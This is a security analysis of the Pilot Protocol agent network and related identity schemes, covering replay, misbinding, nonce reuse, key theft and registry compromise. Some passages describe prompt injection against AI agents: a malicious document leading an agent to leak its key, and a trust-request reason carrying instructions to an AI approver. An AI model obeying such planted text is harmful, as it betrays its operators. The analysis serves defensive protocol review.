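The Go implementation checks a packet's counter against the replay window and marks it as seen before decrypting the packet. An attacker could try to send garbage with counters that A has not used yet, so that A's real packets look like replays when they arrive. To prevent this, the software removes the mark if decryption fails.

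### Replaying a signed frame

A's signature does not cover B's identity, B's X25519 key, a timestamp or a challenge. Ed25519 is deterministic, so A's daemon sends every peer the same PILA frame for as long as it keeps X. An attacker who records that frame can send it to any agent later, and it will pass every check until the registry lists a different key for A. The frame establishes only aliveness on Lowe's scale.

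The recording does not let the attacker impersonate A. B's daemon derives a session key from y and X, and the attacker can't compute it without x or y, so they can't read what B sends to A or produce a packet that B will accept.

The attacker can more easily disrupt the connection. Suppose A's daemon has restarted with a new X25519 key and agreed on a new session key with B. If the attacker now sends the old frame, B's daemon may replace the working session key with one that A can no longer compute, and then fail to decrypt A's packets. After five failed decryptions in a row, the Go implementation discards the session key if it is at least three seconds old and runs a new handshake, but the attacker can send the old frame again. The software also updates its record of a peer's internet address after a key exchange, so the replayed frame may lead B's daemon to send traffic meant for A to the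 attacker's machine. The attacker could not decrypt that traffic but could discard it.

If x leaks, anyone who also has the recording can complete handshakes as A. The old signature has no expiry date, so A can't stop them by switching to a new X25519 key and has to replace its identity key instead.

### Misbinding in Pilot

The two cases below are based on a reading of the specification, not on a demonstrated attack. In both, E has its own node ID and registered key, and it controls the path between A and B.

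In the first case, A wants to reach B. E intercepts A's frame and sends B a frame of its own that contains A's X25519 key (the Ed25519 public keys are left out here for brevity):

```
A → E:  A, X, sig_A("auth", A, X)      (E intercepts this)
E → B:  E, X, sig_E("auth", E, X)
B → E:  B, Y, sig_B("auth", B, Y)
E → A:  B, Y, sig_B("auth", B, Y)      (unchanged)
```

Every check succeeds. A's daemon stores the session key under B's name, while B's daemon stores the same key under E's name.

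In Pilot, however, B does not credit A's prepaid voucher to E. A's daemon sends the voucher in a packet that carries A's node ID. If E leaves the ID unchanged, B's daemon looks for a key under A's ID and finds either none or one from an earlier session. If E replaces the ID with its own, B's daemon finds the right key, but the tag fails verification because A's daemon computed it with A's ID as associated data, and E cannot compute a new tag without the key.

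Packets in the other direction do decrypt. Suppose E first asks B for a truck in an ordinary session and then sends the misleading frame before B replies. B's daemon encrypts its confirmation for E under the new key, and E forwards the packet to A. The packet carries B's ID, A's daemon has the right key under B's name, and the tag is valid. A may then mistake the confirmation of E's truck for confirmation of its own.

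The second case starts with A contacting E, which also sells freight. E passes A's frame on to B unchanged and answers A with a frame that contains B's X25519 key:

```
A → E:  A, X, sig_A("auth", A, X)
E → B:  A, X, sig_A("auth", A, X)      (unchanged)
B → E:  B, Y, sig_B("auth", B, Y)
E → A:  E, Y, sig_E("auth", E, Y)
```

Now A's daemon stores the key under E's name, and B's daemon stores it correctly under A's. A asks E to collect forty pallets, E forwards the packet to B, and B's daemon decrypts a genuine order from A. B may send a truck that A never ordered from B. B's replies fail at A's end for the same reason the voucher failed in the first case.

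The receiver always learns the true sender because the tag covers the sender's ID. The intended recipient appears only in the destination field of the inner header. E cannot change that field, since it lies inside the authenticated encryption, but this protects the receiver only if its daemon compares the field with its own address. Teodor defines the field but does not state that daemons must discard packets addressed to someone else, though most network software routinely discards such packets. With that check, neither the misdirected confirmation nor the misdirected order would reach an agent, and E could do little more than stall the connection.

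The sender ID in the tag serves much the same purpose as the MAC on the sender's name in SIGMA. In SIGMA, however, A checks the other side's MAC before sending any data, while Pilot's exchange does not require A to wait. If A's daemon held the order until it had decrypted one packet from E, the second attack would fail, because E cannot produce a packet that A can decrypt. WireGuard's responder waits in a similar way.

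A simpler repair would be to add both node IDs to the HKDF label. In the second case, A would derive a key for "A and E" and B would derive one for "A and B", so neither could decrypt the other's traffic. But changing the label would cut off every existing installation. *keyexchange* warns developers that the label is frozen, so the repair would require a new protocol version.

### One X25519 key across restarts

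In Teodor's draft, a daemon makes one X25519 key pair when it starts, so two daemons that repeat the handshake without restarting derive the same session key again. Teodor writes that each key exchange produces a fresh session key, but this is true only if at least one daemon makes a new X25519 key for the exchange. The Go package also holds a single X25519 key pair per daemon and uses it with all peers.

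A documented fault on 11 May 2026 shows that the key could last even longer. One daemon restarted with a saved X25519 key, so the two sides did not run a new signed exchange. It reset its packet counter to 1, but the receiving daemon had already received packets numbered up to about 50. The receiver dropped each new packet as a replay because its counter was already marked as used.

A new random prefix did not help, because the replay window compares only the counters. The software had a recovery procedure for repeated decryption failures, but it never started because the receiver rejected these packets before trying to decrypt them. The connection would have recovered once the sender's counter passed 50, but with no packets getting through, nothing prompted the sender to keep sending.

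A related fault on the same day left a receiver at counter 8,518 while the sender was at about 400, far outside the replay window. Pilot Protocol's *Changelog* (2026) lists an earlier fix, in April, for a similar problem: a mismatch in the replay window after half-finished key exchanges.

Version 1.10.0 counts these rejections. After 30 in a row without a successful decryption, the daemon discards the session key and starts a new exchange, provided the key is at least three seconds old. To avoid losing data, a daemon keeps up to four packets, no more than five seconds old, and resends them under the new key.

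This gets the connection working again, but it does not by itself change the session key. If neither side has changed its X25519 key, the session key stays the same and the new replay window starts empty. Packets that an attacker recorded before the reset would decrypt and pass the replay check a second time. The attacker might be able to cause the reset by sending one recorded packet 30 times on a quiet connection, since the daemon cannot distinguish these replays from the ones in the May fault.

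This too is an inference from the documentation, and other checks may prevent a replay. Pilot's reliable streams use sequence numbers, which would probably expose old data as duplicates. Teodor describes no such check for datagrams, which are single messages sent outside any stream, so an agent that takes orders by datagram should number each order and refuse repeats.

### The cost to forward secrecy

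A session key can be computed from one side's private X25519 key and the other side's public key, and the public keys travel unencrypted in the PILA frames. A thief who obtains A's private key x can therefore combine it with B's public key Y from a recorded handshake and decrypt the session, even if B has erased y. The daemons erase K after each handshake, but this doesn't help because the thief can compute it again.

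How much the thief can read depends on how long the daemon keeps x, and Pilot's documents are inconsistent on this. The article on encryption describes new keys for every tunnel and states that a shared secret cannot repeat.

| Lifetime of the X25519 key | Where the lifetime comes from | Recorded traffic that a thief of x can read |
|---|---|---|
| One tunnel | Pilot Protocol's article | That tunnel |
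| Until the daemon restarts | Teodor's draft | All tunnels since the last start |
| Across restarts | The May fault in *keyexchange* | All tunnels since the daemon made the key |

Under any of these lifetimes, someone who steals only the Ed25519 key cannot decrypt old sessions, so Pilot has forward secrecy in that narrow sense. But an X25519 key saved on disk is a second long-lived secret, and someone who copies the disk will probably get both keys. Similarly, if a daemon follows the draft and runs for three months without a restart, someone who reads its memory could decrypt three months of traffic.

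Later documents do not make clear which lifetime now applies to the X25519 key. A June 2026 copy of Pilot Protocol's user documentation describes the Ed25519 pair as the identity the daemon stores, and X25519 as the source of "per-tunnel shared secrets". Teodor's README for version 1.12.5, dated 13 July 2026, lists the same algorithms and gives no lifetime for the X25519 key. The developers may have fixed the problem by then, but both descriptions would also fit software that still had it.

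### Repeated nonces

Keeping the same session key across restarts also risks reusing nonces. Each restart begins a new run of packets with a new random prefix and resets the counter to near zero. If two runs under the same key have the same prefix, the second reuses the first's nonces from the beginning until the shorter run ends.

With n restarts there are about n²/2 pairs of runs, and each pair has a 1 in 2³² chance of using the same prefix. The chance of at least one match is roughly n²/2³³, as long as the result is small, or about 0.01% for 1,000 restarts and 1.2% for 10,000. A daemon that restarts once a day takes almost three years to reach 1,000 restarts, but one that crashes every ten minutes reaches 1,000 in a week and 10,000 in about ten weeks. Restarts on either side count because A and B share the key. A repeated handshake also counts if it makes a daemon pick a new prefix without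 changing the key.

The risk is small for most pairs of agents, but a match would be serious. It would also be easy to notice, because the nonces are readable in every packet.

GCM encrypts a message by XORing it with a stream of pseudorandom bits that depends only on the key and the nonce. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If two packets use the same nonce under the same key, an attacker can XOR their ciphertexts, which cancels out the stream and leaves the XOR of the two messages. For example, if one message has a "4" (stored as 34 in hexadecimal) where the other has a "9" (stored as 39), the attacker gets 0D at that position and can work out the "9" by guessing the "4". Agents often send messages from templates, which makes such guesses easier.

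The damage to authentication lasts longer. A GCM tag is a hash of the ciphertext XORed with a mask. The hash depends on a secret number H, which stays the same for as long as the key does, and the mask depends on the nonce. When two packets have the same nonce, XORing their tags cancels the masks and leaves an equation in which only H is unknown. The equation has a limited number of solutions, which the attacker can test against other packets. With H, the attacker can intercept a later packet, flip bits to turn forty pallets into ninety, and adjust the tag to match.

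The draft leaves the HKDF salt empty. If each daemon sent a random value in the handshake and both values went into the salt, every handshake would produce a new session key even when the X25519 keys stayed the same. Old packets would no longer decrypt after a reset, and a repeated prefix would be harmless. Forward secrecy would still require new X25519 keys, because an observer could read the random values.

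### The port 443 channel

Agents can add a second layer of encryption inside the tunnel by connecting to virtual port 443, the port number secure websites use. For each connection, the two sides run a separate X25519 exchange and derive a key with the label "pilot-secure-v1". Teodor presents this as a safeguard in case someone breaks the tunnel encryption, for instance by taking over a daemon that forwards traffic in a future version of the network.

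As Teodor describes it, this exchange has no signatures, so a hostile daemon in the middle could read everything. But in the Go implementation, each side can follow the key exchange with a 92-byte message that contains its node ID, a timestamp, a 16-byte nonce and a signature. The signature covers the other three fields, plus a label and the sender's X25519 key for that connection.

| | Tunnel handshake | Port 443 channel in the Go implementation |
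|---|---|---|
| Signed data | Label, node ID, X25519 key | Label, node ID, X25519 key, timestamp, 16-byte nonce |
| How the signature travels | Unencrypted | Inside the new encrypted channel |
| X25519 key | One per daemon start, or longer | One per connection |
| Prefix of the GCM nonce | Random | Fixed, 1 for the server and 2 for the client |

The timestamp and nonce limit how long a recorded message is useful. The receiver checks the timestamp and remembers recent nonces, so it can reject both an old message and a second copy of a recent one. The signer picks the nonce, so it is not a challenge. Freshness depends on both machines having roughly correct clocks and on the receiver keeping its list of nonces.

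Like the tunnel signature, this one covers neither the recipient's identity nor the other side's X25519 key. Misbinding is still harder, because the message is sent under authenticated encryption, which serves the same purpose here as the MAC in SIGMA. To replace A's name with its own, E would have to encrypt a message under a key it cannot compute.

The fixed prefixes prevent the two sides from ever using the same nonce, while the tunnel's random prefixes only make a match unlikely. Fixed prefixes also require a new key for each connection, because if two connections shared a key, every nonce would repeat, starting with the first packet.

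Signing is optional on port 443. A program that supplies no identity key gets an encrypted but unauthenticated channel, and the software indicates this by reporting the peer's node ID as 0. A developer who assumes port 443 works as it does for a secure website could easily miss that signing is optional.

### Unsigned and plaintext fallbacks

A signed handshake helps only if an attacker cannot make the two sides skip it. Teodor recommends PILA for any daemon with a saved identity key and lets a daemon without one use PILK. A 40-byte PILK frame contains the node ID and the X25519 key but no signature. As in any unsigned exchange, an active attacker can replace the keys, and the relay that forwards packets between machines behind office routers would be well placed to do so.

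The draft also has a weaker fallback, in which the daemons communicate in plaintext if a peer does not respond to the key exchange. Teodor describes this as backward compatibility but elsewhere requires AES-256-GCM for all internet-facing deployments. The two rules conflict whenever the key exchange fails, and an attacker on the path can make it fail by discarding the PILA and PILK frames. The attacker could then read the pallet order. The inner header's checksum detects only accidental errors, because an attacker who changes forty to ninety can compute a new one.

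The Go implementation is stricter about unsigned exchanges. If a daemon has an identity key and receives a PILK frame from a peer with a registered key, it refuses the frame and replies with PILA, so E cannot force A and B, who both have registered keys, into an unsigned exchange. If the peer has no registered key, the daemon still accepts PILK and records the session as unauthenticated.

Accepting unsigned frames also takes computing time, because anyone can invent node IDs and make the daemon do an X25519 calculation for each. The software therefore stops accepting new unsigned sessions when it holds 16,384 session keys. Pilot Protocol introduced a limit on unsigned exchanges in April 2026, according to its changelog.

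*keyexchange* does not describe a matching refusal of plaintext. To meet Teodor's requirement on the open internet, a daemon would have to refuse any peer that does not complete a key exchange, which would cut off some old or misconfigured installations. The developers accepted a similar loss on 30 April 2026, when they ended support for versions older than 1.7.0 after finding about 14,000 nodes on old software that could not update itself.

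## Where an agent's public key comes from and how it is replaced

B's daemon checks A's signature against the public key it has on record for A. If the record contains E's key instead, E's signature passes every check and B opens an encrypted session with an impostor. B therefore needs a reliable way to get A's key, learn when A has replaced it, and stop accepting a stolen key.

Pilot uses a central registry to provide and replace agents' public keys. Other systems use certificates from an authority, short-lived credentials for running programs, or identifiers that agents create for themselves. Some simply store the first key they receive.

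### Enrolling with Pilot's registry

A Pilot daemon enrols by sending the registry its public key, its network addresses and an owner's name or email address. The registry assigns a node ID and stores the key with it. A daemon that restarts and registers again with the same key gets the same node ID. Vulture Labs, Pilot's developer, runs the registry that production daemons use by default, according to the registry software's documentation, Pilot Protocol's *server* (2026). Operators can also run their own registry, as Pilot Protocol's *pilotprotocol* (2026) explains, but the installer configures the daemon to use the public one.

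Basic enrolment does not establish that A belongs to the wholesaler. A company can link its agents to itself by connecting the registry to its own login system. *identity* (2026), the documentation for the registry's key-handling package, covers login tokens from such a system and an "external ID" that the registry stores for the node. But reading that ID requires the registry's admin token, so the freight company would not normally see it.

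In July 2026, Pilot Protocol's *badgeverify* (2026) also documented a "verified address" badge, a signed statement that somebody verified a node ID through GitHub, Google or WorkOS. An application checks the badge offline against a public key it already has, so the registry can't forge one. The badge gives the provider and the date but not the account. B learns that someone with a GitHub account verified the address, which could equally be true of E. The badge is tied to the node ID, and if it does not also cover the public key, it would remain valid after the registry listed a different key for the same node.

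### Who makes the private key

Pilot's documents differ on where the key pair comes from. Teodor writes in the draft that each node receives its Ed25519 key pair from the registry. According to Pilot Protocol's *Secure AI Agent Communication*, the daemon creates the pair itself, saves the private key on its own disk, and registers only the public key.

If the registry generates the key pair, it has A's private key, at least briefly. Anyone who controls the registry then, or later finds the key in a log or backup, can sign as A, and no other agent could notice because the signatures would match A's real public key. The wholesaler could also plausibly deny any order, since it was never the only holder of the key. If the daemon generates the pair, a dishonest registry has to list a false public key to impersonate A, which A or an agent that remembers the real key can detect.

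The more recent code supports the second account. *crypto* (2026), the documentation of Pilot's cryptography package from 29 May, includes functions that generate a random key pair and save it to a local file. Pilot Protocol's *common* (2026), from 3 July, still gives an example in which a program creates its identity locally. Current daemons therefore almost certainly make their own keys, and the sentence in the draft probably describes an older design. The registry's client library still has a registration call that sends no public key, which would fit that design. An operator who isn't sure how an old agent enrolled can generate a new key pair locally and replace the old key.

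Users must still trust the developer even when the key is generated locally. Pilot's installer sets up an updater that checks for new releases every hour and installs them automatically. Whoever controls those releases could ship a daemon that copies the private key off the machine.

### What a compromised registry can do

Teodor calls the registry a trusted third party and says that compromising it could lead to public key substitution, address hijacking, locator spoofing and metadata harvesting.

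Suppose E has taken over the registry, and A and B have never communicated. When A and B look each other up, the registry returns E's public key to both. If E also controls the path between them, it can carry out the man-in-the-middle attack that the signatures were supposed to prevent, and neither daemon can detect it. Address hijacking, or reassigning A's virtual address to another node, has much the same effect on anyone who contacts A for the first time.

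Locator spoofing, in which the registry returns a wrong internet address for A, is less serious on its own. B's packets go to E's machine, but the handshake fails because E cannot sign as A. An intruder in the registry can also harvest metadata without returning any false answers. The intruder can list the nodes on Pilot's main network, which ordinary users can't do, and can read which agents have approved each other.

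If B connects to the registry over plain TCP, an attacker on the path between them could change the key in an unsigned reply without breaking into the registry. Pilot's client library also supports TLS, with or without a pinned certificate. Pinning means the client accepts only a certificate whose fingerprint the operator has configured. TLS without pinning may not help much, because the server generates its own certificate if its operator supplies none, and a client can't judge that certificate without the fingerprint. Teodor makes pinning optional, but operators who use the registry across the open internet should treat it as necessary.

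Most of the draft's other safeguards stop outsiders from changing a node's record. A change needs a signature from the node's key or an admin token, but the registry itself checks these, so an intruder who controls the registry can skip the check. Standby servers keep the service available if the main one fails, but they copy its full state, including any false key. The registry also keeps an audit log of key rotations and other changes. The log overwrites its oldest entries when full, and an intruder might be able to edit it unless the operator exports it to another system.

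### Replacing a key in Pilot

To rotate its key, A's daemon sends the registry the new public key and a signature made with the current private key. The registry looks up the current public key, verifies the signature, and makes the change only if nobody else has rotated the key in the meantime. It also records the date and how many times the key has changed, and A can set an expiry date.

A thief who has A's current private key can also sign a request to replace it. If the thief acts before A does, the registry lists the thief's new public key as A's, and A can no longer sign a request to change it back. Pilot Protocol lists "key recovery" as one purpose of the email address an operator can give the daemon. Recovery is a second way to replace a key, so it is no safer than the check on that address.

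A's new key also has to reach the agents that already know A, because their daemons keep the key they fetched earlier instead of asking the registry again. This cache protects B if the registry is compromised later, because B checks A's signature against the genuine key it already has. But if A replaces a stolen key, B's daemon may keep accepting the stolen key and reject the new one. *keyexchange* describes a function for deleting a cached key but gives no expiry time for cached keys.

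### Certificates

A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a name. A's operator generates a key pair and sends the authority the public key in a signed request. The authority then checks the operator's right to the name. For a web domain, it usually asks the operator to publish a random value there. A sends its certificate during the handshake, and B's software already has the authority's public key, so B doesn't need to look anything up.

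Any authority that B's software trusts, even one A has never dealt with, can issue a certificate for A's name. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued at least 531 false certificates. An attacker used one of them, issued for Google's domains, to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. Someone who controls the wholesaler's domain for a few minutes can also pass the check and get a certificate that lasts for months.

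Replacing a certificate is routine, but revoking one works poorly. The authority adds the certificate's serial number to a revocation list, which B's software has to download, and many programs never do. Go's standard TLS library, for example, doesn't check for revocation unless the developer adds that step. The industry has responded by shortening certificate lifetimes. Since March 2026, public authorities may issue web certificates for at most 200 days, and the limit falls to 47 days in March 2029.

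Public web certificates are also less suited to mutual TLS than they used to be. In February 2026, Let's Encrypt, the largest public authority, stopped marking its standard certificates as valid for clients. Two companies whose agents call each other will usually need a private authority, which also means fewer organisations could issue a false certificate.

### SPIFFE

SPIFFE, a standard that Otsuka and colleagues rated as ready for production, uses much shorter lifetimes. Each program gets a name such as spiffe://wholesaler.example/ordering, and the company runs its own certificate authority. Nobody has to put a password or key on the machine beforehand. In SPIRE, the most common implementation, a helper program on each machine first proves to the authority which machine it is running on, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider. When A starts, the helper looks up details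 about it in the operating system, such as its user account or container image, and checks them against the operator's rules. If they match, the helper generates a key pair, gets a certificate for it, and gives both to A.

The certificate lasts one hour by default, and the helper replaces both it and the key about halfway through. The operator can stop these renewals by deleting A's rule. SPIRE doesn't revoke individual certificates, so A's last certificate stays valid until it expires.

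The wholesaler's authority could issue a certificate in A's name, and so could an intruder with full control of A's machine. B would reject one from an outside authority, because it accepts names under wholesaler.example only from the wholesaler's authority. The freight company must first get that authority's public key. It can download the key over ordinary HTTPS, which brings back the dependence on web certificates, or the two companies can exchange it by hand.

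SPIFFE names a kind of program rather than a single copy. If the wholesaler runs ten copies of its ordering agent under the same rule, all ten share a name, but each has its own key.

### Decentralised identifiers

A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a name that its holder creates without a registrar. Resolving the DID produces a document that lists its public keys. How that works depends on the type of DID:

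- With did:key, the identifier is itself an encoded public key. Nobody can substitute another key, but the holder can't rotate it either, because a new key makes a new identifier.
- With did:web, the document is a file on a website. Whoever controls the site or its domain name can change the key.
- With a ledger-based DID, the document or its changes are on a blockchain. Only an authorised key can change them, but a verifier that relies on someone else's server to read the blockchain has to trust that server's answer.

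Suppose E generates a key pair, creates a DID from it, and signs B's challenge. B learns that the holder of the key the DID was made from is present, but not who E is. E could create a thousand DIDs in a few seconds and attach a profile to one of them claiming that it belongs to the wholesaler. A DID that no one vouches for proves only that the same key is being used each time. Even so, if the holder of a DID has ordered and paid for freight every week for six months, B has some reason to accept the next order.

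To prove more, A needs a verifiable credential, which is a set of claims about A signed by an issuer. For example, a trade association might sign a statement that A's DID belongs to the wholesaler. A presents the credential and signs it together with a nonce from B. B then needs the association's public key and a reason to trust the association. B no longer relies on the registrar, but it still relies on a third party to connect keys with companies.

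### AgentDID

Xu, Liu and colleagues (*AgentDID*, 2026) built a system of this kind for AI agents. A controller generates the agent's keys and registers its DID on a blockchain. An issuer checks claims about the agent's permissions and capabilities, then signs credentials for them. Before two agents work together, the verifying agent sends a challenge, and the other replies with its credentials and a signature.

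Xu and colleagues add a check on the agent's current state, because a credential issued last month can't show whether the agent is overloaded today or has lost the context of its task. Their verifier requests evidence of such conditions as part of the challenge. The design also draws on publicly detectable watermarks, statistical patterns in a language model's output that let anyone test where the text came from.

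The system was tested on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain, including throughput experiments with many agents authenticating at once. Latency stayed within seconds, and blockchain fees stayed below one US dollar. Those figures look acceptable for enrolling an agent that will run for weeks. For an agent that starts up for a single tool call, enrollment could take longer and cost more than the call itself, even if the fee were only a few cents. Fees on a test network are also only an estimate of what users would pay on the real one.

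The title of the AgentDID paper describes the scheme as "trustless", but the security analysis assumes that controllers and issuers behave correctly. A controller that keeps a copy of the private key can impersonate the agent, just as a registry that generated the key could. AgentDID removes the need for a single provider that everyone trusts, but each agent still depends on its own controller and issuers.

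### Remembering the first key

The simplest method needs no outside party. B's software accepts whatever key A presents on first contact, stores it, and afterwards refuses any other key for that name. Engineers call this trust on first use, and SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote servers, has worked this way for decades. Storing a key and accepting only that key is called pinning.

An attacker on the path at first contact can substitute a key, and B will then remember the wrong one. After that, nobody can substitute a key unnoticed, not even a registry or an authority. The weakness is that B cannot tell a routine replacement from an attacker's key. SSH shows a warning and leaves the decision to a person, who often accepts the new key without checking. An AI agent should not make that decision, since a message claiming that "our key changed last night" might persuade it. The freight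 company can have its software refuse the new key until an employee confirms it by telephone, or accept it only if it is signed with the old key.

Revocation is also manual. The wholesaler must tell everyone who stored the key that it is no longer valid, and may not have a list of them.

Pilot combines this method with its registry. A daemon gets A's key from the registry the first time and caches it, so a later substitution works only against daemons that have not met A or have lost their stored copy.

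### Signed Agent Cards

In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025, each agent has an Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's skills, address and accepted login methods. The card is usually at a fixed location on the agent's website. Anyone who controls the website or its domain name can replace an unsigned card.

Version 1.0 of the specification lets the provider sign the card but doesn't require it. The signer puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't affect the signature, and then signs everything except the signature field. The signature's header must identify the signing key and may include a web address for downloading it. Clients should verify at least one signature before they trust a card. A card can carry several signatures, so a provider can sign with both its old and new keys while replacing a key.

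If E replaces the card, it can sign the new one with its own key and change the web address in the header to a page that lists that key, and the signature will be valid. B's software therefore has to accept keys only from addresses it already associates with the wholesaler, or keep its own list of trusted keys. B still needs one of the sources described above for the key, even when the card is signed.

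A genuine signature also doesn't make a card's contents true. Xu and colleagues cite the security firm Trustwave's analysis of a malicious agent that exaggerates its skills in its card. The agent doesn't fake its identity, but the exaggeration leads other agents to choose it for most of the work.

### A key stolen at noon

Suppose a thief copies A's private key at noon, and A's operator notices and revokes it at 1:00. The thief may not have had to break into the machine. Pilot saves the key in a file that only the owner's user account can read, but if someone restores the file from a backup with looser permissions, the software only logs a warning, according to *crypto*. An agent that runs under the same account as the daemon can also read the file, so it might send the key to someone if it follows instructions in a malicious document.

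The table shows how long B accepts new sessions from the thief if A's web certificate has 60 days left, A's SPIFFE certificate was issued at 11:40, and B caches DID documents for an hour.

| Source of A's key | Noon to 1:00 | After 1:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's registry, B has never met A | Accepted | Refused at once |
| Pilot's registry, B has A's key cached | Accepted | Accepted until B's daemon drops the cached key, with no documented limit |
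| Web certificate, B ignores revocation | Accepted | Accepted for 60 days |
| Web certificate, B downloaded a seven-day revocation list at 9:00 that morning | Accepted | Accepted for up to a week, until B downloads a new list |
| SPIFFE certificate | Accepted until 12:40, when it expires | Refused |
| did:key | Accepted | Accepted until B blocks that identifier |
| did:web or ledger-based DID | Accepted | Accepted until 2:00 at the latest, when B's copy of the document runs out; slightly later if the ledger is slow to record the change |
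| First key remembered | Accepted | Accepted until someone at the freight company deletes the key |

Only SPIFFE stops the thief before anyone notices the theft. This works less well if the thief still has access to the machine, because the helper program will keep supplying new certificates. One issued just before 1:00 would last until almost 2:00.

The Pilot and DID rows also hold only if A acts first. In Pilot, the thief could rotate A's key at 12:05. Under the definition Xu and colleagues use, any authorised key can update a DID document, so the thief could remove A's other keys from it. A DID holder can guard against this by authorising only a separate key, kept offline, to make updates.

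Revocation may not end a session that is already open. If the thief connected at 12:30, B's software has a session key and may not check the identity key again until the next handshake. In Pilot, B's operator can cut the thief off sooner by withdrawing approval of A, but every other agent that has approved A has to do the same.

A thief who has A's old key can also backdate signed documents. At 3:00 the thief can sign an order and date it 11:00 that morning, before the theft, and the signature will be valid for the old key. B can safely reject the order only if it relies on the time it received the order, or on a timestamp from someone the thief doesn't control.

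### Public logs of keys

Under the schemes above, A has no reliable way to learn that an authority or registry has given out a false key in A's name. Key transparency addresses this by having the registry publish every key change in a log that it can add to but cannot rewrite without being detected. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage use such logs for their users' keys, and Certificate Transparency does the same for web certificates.

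The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until only one value, the root, remains. Changing any entry would change the root. To prove that A's key is in a log of a million entries, the operator sends B about 20 hashes, from which B's software can recompute the root. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

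A dishonest registry can only give B a false key for A by putting that key in the log, where A's software can find it. The registry could show A and B different logs, but those logs would have different roots. A and B can detect this by comparing roots, either directly or through independent "witnesses" that sign each root they see.

The log doesn't stop B from accepting the false key. If A checks once an hour, E may have almost an hour to place orders before A finds the entry, and A still has to warn B. Someone also has to check the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025.

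A log would not have revealed the theft at noon either, because the thief used the key that the log correctly listed for A. Pilot's draft does not specify such a public log. An operator can approximate one by regularly looking up its own agent from a separate machine and comparing the result with the real key. However, a registry that gives different answers to different callers would pass this check.

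## Mutual approval before two agents may talk

B's software can check that a connection comes from the key listed for A, but it still has to decide whether to accept anything from A. The freight company may want orders only from existing customers, and E, the rival's agent, also has a genuine key. Answering anyone, as a public web server usually does, is riskier for an agent because every message it accepts costs money to process and becomes input to an AI model, which a hostile message can redirect. Some agent networks therefore settle whether two agents may communicate before either model receives a message.

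### Pilot's trust handshake

Agents in Pilot are private by default. The registry doesn't list the nodes on the main network, so A has to get B's node ID or name from somewhere else, such as the freight company's website. The registry gives out an agent's internet address only if the agent has chosen to be public, the two agents have already approved each other, or both belong to the same smaller network within Pilot. In April 2026, Pilot Protocol acknowledged that agents were struggling to find suitable peers and announced plans for "guide agents" to help them.

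To get approval, A uses the trust handshake, which runs on virtual port 444 and is separate from the signed handshake that sets up encryption. Pieced together from Teodor's draft, the process for two private agents goes like this:

1. A's daemon writes a request with both node IDs and a written reason, such as "to book collections from our warehouse". It signs part of the request and sends it to the registry.
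2. The registry forwards the request to B's daemon, which checks the signature against the public key the registry lists for A.
3. B's side approves or rejects the request.
4. If B's side approves, the registry records A and B as a trust pair. The record survives restarts.
5. A's daemon asks the registry for B's internet address and now gets an answer.
6. A's daemon sends its first packet to that address. It tries three times directly and then three times through a relay. Once the two daemons have exchanged keys, the pallet order can travel through the encrypted tunnel.

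If B is public, A's daemon can skip the registry and send the request to port 444. That port is inside the overlay, so the two daemons set up a tunnel and exchange packets before anyone has approved the request.

Mutual approval also lets two agents connect on any port, so a wholesaler that the freight company approved for bookings can try B's file-transfer port. The draft includes a list of allowed ports for each network, but reserves it for future use.

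### Three routes to approval

B's side can approve a request in three ways:

- **Both asked.** If B has independently sent A a request, the software approves the pair automatically.
- **Shared network.** If A and B belong to the same network, other than the main one that every agent joins, approval is also automatic.
- **Manual.** Otherwise the request waits until B's operator approves or rejects it.

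On the shared-network route, nobody on B's side looks at A or reads its reason, though somebody may have vetted A when it joined the network. When both sides have sent requests, each may have thought about the other first, but the software can't check this. Two copies of a setup script that send requests to each other's node IDs will also be approved. Only the manual route makes A wait until someone has had a chance to look at the request.

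The approver may not be a person. Teodor leaves the decision to the operator, but programs send trust-handshake commands to the daemon through the same local connection that the agent uses for its messages. Unless the operator puts approval behind a separate control, the agent can probably approve requests itself. When the agent decides, the stranger's written reason for the request becomes part of an AI model's input, and it could contain instructions to approve.

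### What the signature on a request covers

Suppose A's node ID is 4021 and B's is 877. When a request goes through the registry, A's daemon signs exactly these characters:

```
handshake:4021:877
```

The signature covers the recipient's identity, so nobody can redirect A's request to a different agent, but it covers nothing else. The consequences below come from reading the specification, and nobody has demonstrated them as attacks.

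A's signature does not cover the written reason, so anyone who can alter messages on their way through the registry can replace the reason without invalidating the signature. The attacker could insert instructions aimed at an AI model that approves requests for B, or make a genuine request look suspicious so that B's operator rejects it. If the freight company later reviews why it approved A, it can't use the signature to establish what reason A gave.

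The signature also covers no date or nonce, so it is the same every time A asks B. Suppose B approves A in May and revokes the approval in June. If an attacker resends the May request in July, the signature is still valid unless A has changed its identity key. B's operator sees what looks like a new request and may assume that A's operator wants to reconnect. If A and B share a network, B's daemon may approve the old request without asking anyone, since the draft doesn't require it to keep a record of revocations.

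A replayed request from A may lead B to reopen a connection it had cut off, even though A hadn't asked to reconnect at that time. The attacker gains little from this directly, because it still can't complete a signed handshake as A. A doesn't need a replay, since it can always sign a new request.

The signed text also doesn't distinguish a request from an acceptance. The draft requires the same text for all relayed trust messages, so if acceptances are relayed, an attacker could present A's old request as A's acceptance of a new request from B.

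An intruder who controls the whole registry has simpler options, such as giving out B's address or a false public key for A. The gaps in the signature matter more against someone who can only change traffic to and from the registry, for instance over an unencrypted connection. Pilot could close these gaps by adding the message type, the time, a nonce and a hash of the reason to the signed text.

### Revocation and open networks

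According to Pilot Protocol's changelog for 24 April 2026, a revocation of trust now reaches the other agent "rather than staying local". Before the change, revoking trust did not necessarily prevent further communication immediately, although the draft says it does. If the freight company had found that someone had hijacked B and revoked B's trust pairs, A's daemon could have kept B on its list and gone on accepting its messages.

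The new notice helps only if A's daemon acts on it. If someone has hijacked A, its daemon can ignore the notice, and it already has B's internet address, which the registry can't take back. B's daemon therefore has to reject A's packets.

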